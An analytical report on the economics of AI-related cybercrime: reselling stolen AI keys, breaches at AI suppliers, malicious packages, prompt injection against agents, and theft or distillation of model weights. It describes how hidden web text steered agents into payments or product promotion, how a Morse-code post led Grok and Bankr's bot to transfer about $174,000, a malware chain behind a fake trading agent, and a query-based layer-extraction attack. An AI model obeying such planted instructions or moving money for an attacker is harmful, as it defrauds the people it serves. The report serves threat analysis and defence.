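A reseller charging $60 a month would have to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. The buyers would almost certainly use more than $1 million worth of AI, because few people would pay a thief $60 for something they could buy legally for less. The exceptions are people the providers refuse to serve.

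This table shows what a reseller would earn from $1 million of stolen usage if subscribers used different amounts. The monthly amounts are invented.

| Average monthly use, at official prices | Subscribers that $1 million would supply for a month | Reseller's income |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 16,667 | $1,000,000 |
| $200 | 5,000 | $300,000 |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| $5,000 | 200 | $12,000 |

The top row is also unlikely because it would require so many customers. A breach of WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot, exposed roughly 19,000 users earlier in 2026. Jet Night would have needed nearly that many paying customers to earn what one victim lost in a month. Transfer stations can sell to a larger public, but they also compete with one another on price.

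Prices per token give another rough check. A reseller called CloseRouter advertised GLM, a Chinese model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, against an official price of $1.12. At that discount, usage worth $1 million at the official price would bring in about $47,000. Anyone can download and run GLM, though, so CloseRouter may have had a cheap legal source, and stolen access to the best closed models might sell for more.

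The reseller may also have to share the income with whoever stole the key. Volkov, the access broker, received about a sixth of two ransoms. At that rate, the thief would get about $10,000 of the $60,000 earned from a theft that cost the victim $1 million.

Thieves pay nothing for the tokens they use, so they have no reason to use stolen access sparingly before the key stops working. Selling $1,000 of usage for $60 makes sense if the alternative is to sell nothing before the owner notices. Victims' bills, which make the headlines, are therefore a poor guide to what criminals earn.

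LLMjacking is therefore probably still a much smaller business than ransomware. At $60 a month, resellers would need more than 1.1 million subscribers for a year to match the $820 million that Chainalysis estimates ransomware gangs received in 2025. Bitsight found that AI-related discussion on 16 underground forums grew 45% between February and August 2026, while mentions of ransomware fell 49%. But forum posts don't measure income, and police takedowns and moves to private channels probably explain part of the fall in ransomware mentions.

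A small income can still be attractive if it takes little work. The thief does not have to spread through a network, encrypt anything or negotiate. No one can reverse the theft the way a bank reverses a transfer, because the model has already run. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of recovering the money. A criminal who already runs an infostealer gets AI keys along with bank logins, so selling the keys raises g, the gain per success, with almost no extra work or expense.

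### Compared with mining cryptocurrency

Before criminals could sell stolen AI access, they usually profited from other people's computing power through *cryptojacking*. The thief makes a victim's computers do the calculations that earn new cryptocurrency. The coins go straight to the thief's wallet, so the thief needs no customers. But the income builds up gradually and depends on how much computing power the thief can hijack.

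Google expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking (using stolen access to AI models) over cryptojacking (mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers). Its published comparison covers the victim's bill, which can jump within hours in LLMjacking but rises gradually in cryptojacking. A faster-rising bill means the thief has more AI access to sell before the stolen key stops working, so the forecast is reasonable, but only for thieves who can find buyers. In both crimes, the victim can lose far more than the thief gains.

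Some attackers still prefer mining cryptocurrency to selling stolen AI access. In July 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* that attackers had taken over programs that connect companies to Amazon's AI models and used them for mining. These attackers may not have realised what the AI access was worth, or may have had nobody to sell it to. Criminals have mined for years and need no contacts to do it, but that advantage should shrink as resale services become easier to find.

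### Twelve break-ins at AI suppliers

Read and McCarthy counted at least nine companies providing tools or computing to AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and added three more in early November. One such company can be worth more to a thief than hundreds of separate victims because its customers store their keys with it. A single break-in can give the thief access to many victims, much as exploiting a file-transfer program did for Clop.

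The attackers got in by several methods. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials. Railway suspected a weakness in the system it uses to build customers' software, Warp pointed to an outside supplier, and OpenCode pointed to an old system. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp also saw signs that the attackers had used swarms of AI agents. In all the public reports, the intruders searched the settings where customers keep passwords and keys, and they were especially interested in keys that give access to AI.

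The thieves made money, or tried to, in at least two ways. Customers of OpenCode reported AI bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars. Someone allegedly stole about $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys that a victim had stored at Railway. Both reports come from social media, so the amounts are uncertain. If the $371,000 figure is right, the thief made more from one set of keys than a reseller would probably make from $1 million of stolen AI usage.

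The suppliers can suffer most of all. Zeabur is closing down because of its break-in, a loss that brings the thieves nothing.

Such damage would also give a gang a reason to extort the supplier instead of its customers. A company that depends on developers' trust might pay a lot to keep stolen files private. But a ransom demand would alert the victim to cancel every key, making the stolen keys useless. A gang could use or sell the keys first and demand the ransom afterwards. It would then face the same problem as Clop, whose victims have become less willing to pay for a promise not to publish their files.

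### Packages, add-ons and fake AI products

Criminals can also get developers to install credential-stealing malware themselves. Unit 42 describes malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, from campaigns known as Shai-Hulud and Miasma. A package steals the credentials on a developer's computer and then copies itself into other software that the developer publishes. The attacker incurs F only once because the victims spread the malware.

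Unit 42 thinks the credentials from these campaigns could supply transfer stations for years. This is plausible because many leaked Amazon keys still work, even though their owners could cancel them in minutes. Lightning AI had also been a victim of a related campaign before its October break-in, but nobody has shown that the first theft led to the second.

More recently, criminals have disguised malware as add-ons for AI agents. In a campaign known as FakeGit, someone created about 7,600 fraudulent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to spread malware called SmartLoader. More than 800 posed as *skills*, which teach an agent to do a task, or as *MCP servers*, which connect it to outside tools and data. One imitated a product of the software company Docker. The aim was to get the fakes listed in public directories where developers look for AI add-ons.

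About nine in ten of FakeGit's fake projects posed as something other than AI add-ons, so it was an ordinary malware campaign that added AI to its bait. Pogorelec reports that forum members have been studying how it worked. Criminals tend to copy methods that others have tried, so more fake add-ons are likely.

Some fake AI products skip developers and go after people with cryptocurrency. Pogorelec (2026), in *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords*, describes a campaign that the computer maker HP caught between April and June 2026. A website promised an AI agent that would trade cryptocurrency around the clock. The theft worked like this:

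1. The victim downloaded a program named Trading Agent. It was really a genuine Microsoft tool, so Windows trusted it.
2. When it started, the tool loaded a malicious file that the criminals had placed beside it.
3. The malware, Needle Stealer, looked for any of seven cryptocurrency wallets that run inside a web browser. It closed the browser and replaced the wallet with a fake copy.
4. The victim typed the wallet's password into the copy, which sent it to the criminals. They could then move the money.

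HP's findings explain how the scheme made money, but not how much. Wealth is usually hard to see from outside, but a person who wants a bot to trade cryptocurrency very probably owns some. The fake product therefore served the same purpose as Herley's visible signs, because the victims selected themselves by responding to it. The thieves also didn't need money mules, because they were stealing cryptocurrency.

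Malicious model files, like the ones researchers found on Hugging Face, use the same approach.

### Why AI developers make good targets

A developer's computer may hold keys to several AI providers and passwords for cloud accounts and code. A thief can test the keys within seconds and sell access to strangers.

AI developers also install a lot of new software. Useful tools appear constantly, often from unknown developers, so an unfamiliar name on an add-on is not a warning sign. A company that waited six months to see whether each new tool was safe would avoid some malware but fall behind its competitors.

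Google found that LLMjackers, who use stolen accounts to run AI models, also rent powerful chips on those accounts. A cloud account that already runs large AI jobs may have permission to rent many such chips, and one more expensive job is less likely to stand out there than on a small shop's account.

Unit 42 and Google both recommend spending limits, which reduce what a thief can earn from a stolen key. If a reseller earns about five cents for each dollar of usage, a key with a $500 limit is worth about $25. The limit works only if a thief with a developer's login cannot remove it.

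## When does it pay to plant instructions or false content for AI assistants?

Unlike reselling stolen keys, prompt injection requires fooling a model. Of the AI-specific attacks, its economics are the most like those of phishing. The attacker writes text, puts it where many assistants will read it, and profits if a few of them follow the instructions in it. In 2026 researchers found web pages with text meant to make AI agents spend money, and criminals selling tools for writing such text. Documented thefts are still rare. In the clearest case, someone took about $174,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet and later gave most of it back.

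### Why injection resembles phishing

A language model receives its user's request and the web page it is reading as one stretch of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. An attacker can exploit this by writing ordinary sentences, without the model's weights or any knowledge of how it works.

The fixed cost, F, is low because an attacker can try different wordings on a public assistant for the price of a subscription and see the results within seconds. The cost per target, c, is close to zero because a web page costs about the same however many agents read it.

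N, the number of targets, is harder to raise. A phisher can send a message to anyone with an email address, but a web page only reaches the agents that visit it. Attackers therefore fill their pages with popular search terms so that the pages rank higher in search results. They can also put the instructions in an email or a calendar invitation, which reaches the victim's assistant directly.

The chance of success, p, depends on the model and on how the software presents the page to it. The gain, g, depends mainly on what the agent's owner lets it do.

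| The agent may | What an attacker could get | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise web pages | A recommendation for a product or website | A person still has to act on it |
| Read email and files | Private documents and passwords | The agent needs a way to send them out, and the attacker needs a buyer or someone to extort |
| Run code | Access keys, or control of the computer | Any limits on what the code can reach |
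| Pay by card | Money or goods | Spending limits, refunds and closed accounts |
| Send cryptocurrency | Money that no bank can recover | Spending limits and lists of approved recipients, if the owner has set them |

Requiring a person to approve each action lowers p only if that person can see what they are approving. Unit 42 describes a hypothetical attack in which a web page makes a shopping agent add a $100 gift card to the order and send it to the attacker. If the checkout screen shows only the total, the shopper may mistake the extra $100 for tax or fees and approve it.

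Some owners let their AI assistants act without approval. In *AI agent security*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and make the assistant read the user's email. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, but critical for anyone who had turned on "Act without asking" mode.

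### What researchers have found on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 crawl, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). After removing false matches such as tutorials, they were left with 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
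|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, for example by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than the total because some injections had several purposes. None of the categories is theft of money. About 80% of the injections were in the website operator's own content, and many seem to come from people who don't want machines copying their pages.

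The search would have missed unusual wording, most languages other than English, and pages behind a login. A thief has more reason than a protesting blogger to avoid stock phrases, so the study probably undercounts theft more than protest.

In April 2026 Google reported on a similar search of a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not say how many it found, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. Most of the injections were crude, and Google saw few signs of attackers using the better methods researchers published in 2025.

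Those methods were easy to find. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on flaws in AI tools, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Criminals have mostly not copied this work, just as they mostly did not copy the research on Rowhammer.

A few pages are designed to make money. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes hidden text that tells agents to make a donation, buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid service or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 graded these pages by what the attackers intended because it had little means of seeing which attacks worked, so the pages are evidence only of attempts.

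In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), the security company Zscaler reports finding a website that posed as the manual for a piece of Python software. Hidden text told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. An agent that paid in cryptocurrency received a fake licence key.

Zscaler traced ten code projects by the same operator, each linked to a similar website. One of those sites is the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had described four months earlier, which suggests the operator thought the scheme was worth continuing.

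There is no evidence that any agent paid. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the website asked for, and card payments would not show up there. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's list of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. That summary is AI-generated, and Zscaler's report does not support it.

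Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the operator asked for only $3 to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. But such small payments make it hard to earn much. Zscaler tested the page on an agent running each of 26 models in turn, and the agent paid with four of them. Suppose that real agents obey equally often, about 15% of the time, and that the website cost $300 to set up. To break even, the operator would need visits from 650 agents able to pay without asking anyone. If only 1 in 100 visiting agents can do that, the website would need 65,000 agent visits.

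At $5,000 per payment, a single success would cover the cost many times over. But far fewer people would let an agent send that much to a stranger, so a higher g would come with a lower N.

Criminals have also begun selling tools for this kind of attack. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions sold on closed forums in the summer of 2026, with prices starting at around $150 a month. The tools hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. One produces invitations that appear in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting them, so an assistant asked to summarise the day's meetings would read the hidden text.

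The tools are still experimental. One hides its instructions in a part of the PDF that an assistant may never read. Proofpoint, a security company, had not seen attackers use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. The sellers may earn more from selling the tools to other criminals than those buyers earn from victims.

### Thefts from agents with cryptocurrency wallets

The best-documented theft, on 4 May 2026, involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankr, a service that moves cryptocurrency when users ask it to in posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's held billions of DRB tokens.

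BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describe the attack. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions, then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok decoded the message and posted the result, an instruction for Bankr to send tokens to the attacker. Bankr's bot treated the post as an order from the wallet's owner and transferred three billion tokens, worth about $174,000.

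The attacker quickly sold the tokens and deleted the X account used in the attack. About 80% of the money later came back. A group representing DRB holders said the thief offered to return it only after they had discovered the thief's personal details. If the thief kept the other 20%, the gain was about $35,000.

This was a targeted attack on one unusually rich wallet. Such victims are usually hard to find, but anyone can search public cryptocurrency ledgers for wallets worth attacking. The flaw was also easy to fix. An earlier version of Bankr's bot had ignored posts from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers lost that protection when they rewrote the program.

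Later in May someone emptied 14 other Bankr wallets of about $150,000. According to *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack*, the founder of the security company SlowMist blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. But BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that Bankr told victims to create new wallet keys on clean devices and scan their computers for malware. That advice would make more sense if someone had stolen the keys, so it is unclear whether the second theft involved injection.

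Agents can lose money without any attacker. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* recalls a bot that sent a stranger about $250,000 in tokens because of a coding error.

All these sums are small compared with other cryptocurrency thefts. Thieves took more than $630 million in April 2026, including $285 million from one trading platform. Even if both Bankr thefts were injection attacks, together they equal about 0.05% of that month's losses.

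### Planting content for assistants to repeat

Someone who only wants an assistant to recommend a product doesn't need access to a wallet or a mailbox. Khodayari and colleagues found promotion more than 100 times as often as data theft. The promotional injections included instructions to praise a product, cite a page as the best authority or write only positive reviews, and 48 promoted job candidates.

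Manipulating search rankings works in much the same way. Companies have spent years adjusting their pages to rank higher, and in *Adversarial Machine Learning for fun and Profit*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, Lucas predicted that marketers would do the same to chatbots. They seem to have started, since Google found one elaborate promotional injection that apparently came from an automated marketing program.

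A business that already sells something doesn't need a separate way to make money from planted content, because customers sent by an AI assistant pay like any others. It also runs much less risk of arrest than a thief. These advantages may explain why promotion is so much more common than theft, even though each success is worth less.

Fraudsters can use the same method. Unit 42 found a fake version of a betting site with a visible message in its footer telling AI systems that it was the only official one. Zscaler found a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing assistants to rank the site first. A criminal could plant a fake customer-service number in the same way. People who got the number from an assistant would already want help and expect to reach the real company. Technical-support scammers already know how to make money from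 such calls.

In Zscaler's tests, none of the 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site when the real one was among the material. One model was fooled when it saw the fake alongside other sources but without the real site, and another when it saw only the fake. This suggests that fraudsters would do better to imitate a small company with little about it online than a famous one. But fewer people ask about small companies, so N would be lower.

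A planted page can also keep working for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the pages where they had found injections, and about two thirds already contained an injection a year earlier. But AI companies can demote manipulative pages, as search engines do, and this is easier because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in the study.

### How often injection works, and what it costs to stop

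Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections they had found on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, followed the hidden instructions in 0.6% of runs, and small open models did so in 4.2%. The rates were higher when the software stripped the page to plain text, reaching 8% for the small models.

These figures measure how well crude injections work, since many of the samples were pranks or protests. A thief who tested and refined the wording would probably do better. Zscaler tested a page designed to extract money, and four models (two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) paid, about 15% of those tested. However, the agent had no spending limit, and those four models are now old.

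Giving a model more information about a page makes injection less effective, because the model can see that some of the text is hidden. But longer inputs can be too much for it, as the averages for all 13 models show:

| What the model receives | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
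| The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Everything the server sent | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Showing the model the page as a browser displays it is the best option here, because it stops as many injections as showing it the full code does, with far fewer failures.

Developers can also add a filter that looks for injected instructions. Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker needs only one to get through. Under the profit equation, this seems to depend on the attacker. If the $3 licence scam reaches 10,000 agents able to pay and 15% of them obey, it brings in $4,500. A filter that stops 99% of the attacks cuts that to $45, less than the $300 the website cost.

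An attacker who wants one company's confidential files can keep trying. If the filter lowers the chance of success from 15% to 0.15% per attempt, 500 independent attempts still give a 53% chance of at least one success. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* describes a similar case in Freysa, a game in which players tried to talk an agent into releasing money, where 481 attempts failed before one worked. But Freysa's developers wanted people to keep trying, while a company that notices hundreds of strange emails can block the sender. Willison's argument is therefore strongest where attempts take little money or effort and nobody is monitoring them.

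Human approval is a stronger defence, but it takes time. If checking a payment takes 30 seconds and the checker's time costs $60 an hour, each check costs 50 cents. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the checker catches every fraud. Checking is then worthwhile only for payments above $500. A company that follows this rule would pay for every $3 licence without checking, and Banker suspects the scammers are counting on that.

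Spending limits and lists of approved recipients take less effort because software can enforce them without a person's attention. They also work when the model has been completely fooled. CryptoSlate points out that Bankr already offered a list of approved recipients, which could have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet. Such lists are inconvenient, though, because an agent limited to approved sellers cannot buy from a new one.

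Companies will probably have to keep spending on defences. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company cannot solve indirect prompt injection and then forget it, because the attacks keep changing along with the models.

### Will injection replace phishing?

Google expects injection attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker and criminals can use AI to automate their own work. Attackers who target an assistant that reads every message also don't have to get a person to open the email, as they do in phishing.

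Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well, and the evidence so far favours this view. The FBI receives reports of billions of dollars in fraud losses each year, while the clearest injection theft took $174,000. Criminals can talk employees into moving millions, as they did at Fideuram, but few companies would let an AI agent move that much on its own. Criminals also use AI products to deceive people. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (July 2026) described attackers sharing conversations with Claude that led readers to install password-stealing software.

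Criminals can target people and AI assistants with the same content. The fake software manual showed human visitors the same demand for payment that it hid for agents. One of the tools Proofpoint examined writes an email that asks the recipient for financial data and adds hidden instructions for the recipient's assistant. Adding the hidden text takes almost no extra effort for someone already sending phishing emails, so it can be worth doing even if it rarely works.

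The hidden text can also reveal that the email is malicious. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs, far more often than they obeyed it. If a mail filter did the same, the phisher would lose people who might have fallen for the visible message. Adding an injection to a phishing email pays only if fooling assistants brings in more money than the phisher loses by alerting filters.

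Injection can also help criminals reach people. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for military-style glasses whose page contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to approve it. The scammers had made 24 attempts on the same page, hiding or disguising the instructions in different ways. Unit 42 knew of no case in which such an attack had got past a working review system. But a success would have paid well, because getting past one AI system would have let the scammers show their advertisement to thousands of people.

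## Is a model worth stealing, copying or holding to ransom?

Criminals who resell stolen access or plant instructions for AI assistants don't take the model itself. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying its developer, who could no longer block or monitor its use. But the thief would earn only what a buyer would pay, however much the model cost to train, and most people who might want a stolen model could not make much money with it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

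### Who would buy stolen weights?

The training cost limits the price only for a buyer who would otherwise train an equally good model, and that limit falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If computing prices stay the same, the cost of matching a model t months after someone trained it for V dollars is

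cost = V × 2^(−t/8)

By this formula, a model that cost $78 million would cost $39 million to match after eight months and under $10 million after two years.

Most potential buyers could not train such a model, so they would care about what they could earn by running it. According to RAND, running stolen weights requires computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which an expert might work out from the weights. Just holding a model with a trillion one-byte weights in memory would take 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A gang that rented 16 chips at $3 an hour each would pay about $35,000 a month, while Jet Night sold access to leading models for about $60 a month.

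| Possible buyer | What the weights would be good for | What holds the price down |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | Help with hacking and fraud that no developer can monitor | Free models and cheap stolen accounts |
| Seller of cut-price AI access | A supply that no key's owner can cut off | The cost of chips, and rivals who pay nothing for tokens |
| Ordinary company | A leading model without usage charges | It could not tell customers, staff or auditors where the model came from |
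| Rival AI developer | Studying the design, or training its own model on unlimited answers | Lawsuits, prosecution and employees who might talk |
| State | Secret use in spying, weapons or research | It may prefer its own spies to a criminal it cannot trust |

Rival developers and states could gain the most from a stolen model, since they already have chips and experts and can use it out of public view. But there are few of them, and a thief looking for such a buyer may contact the police by mistake.

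The thief would also struggle to sell the same model twice. Each buyer gets a perfect copy and can resell it for less, and if one buyer posts the file online, nobody else has to pay for it. In 2023 someone put the weights of Meta's Llama online, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND counts these as one definite and one arguable case of a permanent leak of a leading model.

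### How long would the lead last?

Anyone can download a good model for free, so the buyer of a stolen one is paying for a head start. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that head start as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of a given *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind at launch.

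Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so private ones may better reflect what a buyer would notice. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that on hacking, which a criminal would care about most, the best open model scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

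The most a gang could sensibly pay for stolen weights depends heavily on which estimate of the model's lead over free models is used. Suppose the stolen model would bring in an extra $200,000 a month until a free model caught up, and that buying the weights and getting them running takes a month. A three-month lead leaves two useful months, worth $400,000. After about $69,000 for chips, the gang could pay up to $331,000 for the weights. A seven-month lead leaves six useful months, worth $1.2 million, and after about $207,000 for chips the gang could pay up to $993,000. Both figures are upper limits, because the gang could instead use a closed model through a stolen account and put up with the developer's monitoring.

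Honest customers pay for a lead of a few months. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, many people still buy access to the most capable closed model even though open ones keep improving. A thief can't easily reach that market, because those customers buy openly from a company they can hold responsible. Someone who ran a stolen model under another name would look like one more seller of a cheap, unknown model, and would face strong competition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September, at 60% of the price.

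An unreleased model could be worth far more. Raschka points out that his comparison leaves out private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier. A thief who took one would be selling a longer lead, and the buyer could not get the same abilities from a stolen account.

### Breaking in, or finding someone inside

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, the vast majority of which attackers had already used against real computer systems of some kind. Most are traditional, including unpatched flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and bribery. RAND also sorted attackers by what they could spend on one operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the scale:

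| Kind of operation | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| Professional looking for easy chances | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| Standard operation by a leading state | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| Top priority of a leading state | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

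These figures are budgets, not prices for a model. But a syndicate that spent the full $1 million for a 20% chance of success would need a buyer willing to pay $5 million to break even on average. A gang like the one in the example above, which wants a few months of better hacking help, would pay far less.

The experts judged each method against an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-defended developer should be harder to steal from. Size also helps the defender, since the weights of leading models fill terabytes. Copying two terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer's hardware limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which leaves more time to notice it. RAND recommends such hardware limits for companies that want to withstand most operations by leading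 states.

An insider could avoid many of these obstacles, but a well-paid insider is expensive to bribe. An employee who would lose $10 million in pay and shares if caught, and who sees a 30% chance of that, would need a bribe of more than $3 million, three times the syndicate's budget, to cover the expected financial loss alone, without counting the risk of prison.

Deceiving an employee can be cheaper. RAND notes that recruiters can hide who they are and fit their story to what the employee already believes. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might copy a file believing that this will help slow it down. Cleaners and maintenance workers can often get near the target machines too, and a USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs about $180. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

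Rivals have reportedly benefited from an insider at least once. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets may suit a rival better than model weights. A developer can build a stolen method into its own model and sell the result openly, and an insider can pass on a method in a short conversation, without moving terabytes of data.

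### Extracting a model through its answers

In theory, someone could recover a model's weights without breaking into anything. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two commercial models just by sending queries (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a large table of weights to score every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but all the scores come from the same h numbers, so they can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for more than h different prompts can count those independent ways, which reveals h. Further algebra recovers the table itself, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

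"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the final layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for under $20. This revealed the models' hidden dimensions, a measure of their width, to be 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. The paper estimated that extracting the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on features that let customers work out the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

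The attack cost only $20, but a criminal could not have sold the result. If the model's width, h, is 8,000 and its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the table has 800 million numbers. That is 0.08% of the weights in a trillion-weight model, too few to run it. A competitor might like to know the model's width, but that is a small reward even at that cost.

### Copying abilities through thousands of accounts

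Distillation copies what a stronger model can do by training another model on its answers, without copying its weights. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) said it appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. In one project Reuters describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

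The campaigns that American developers complain about are far larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might send, so the developer has to spot what the accounts have in common.

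If each exchange cost five cents, the Alibaba campaign would have cost about $1.4 million. That is under 2% of GPT-4's reported training cost, but the copier still has to train its own model, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

A developer can recover $1.4 million because it already has the chips, engineers and customers to turn the answers into a product and earn money for as long as people use it. A criminal with the same 28.8 million answers would have to sell them to a developer or start an AI company. The developer also wants to stay in business under its own name, so it has a reason to prefer violating a supplier's terms of use to breaking into the supplier's computers. The distinction between the two is less clear when the accounts are fraudulent, and it disappears if the copier uses stolen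 keys, as may have happened after the October break-ins at OpenCode and CommandCode.

### The dispute over Chinese developers

In September 2026 three US agencies made the accusations official in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and that the companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, developers share premium subscriptions across teams and use transfer stations to get around regional restrictions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the data the company got through distillation.

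China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the U.S. government acted against Chinese firms.

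The US and Chinese governments both accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and Reuters states that it is not illegal. The dispute is over permission and scale. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that collecting answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no firm commitments.

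They also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed are good evidence that the practice is widespread and often quite open. Alibaba researchers, for example, published a paper about using GPT-4 this way. But such documents can't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

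The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released later, among the models DeepSeek copied. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain why the advisory names them, but not why it ends the campaign in mid-2025. The agencies may have unpublished evidence. Some of the public figures came from developers who have a commercial interest in restricting their rivals.

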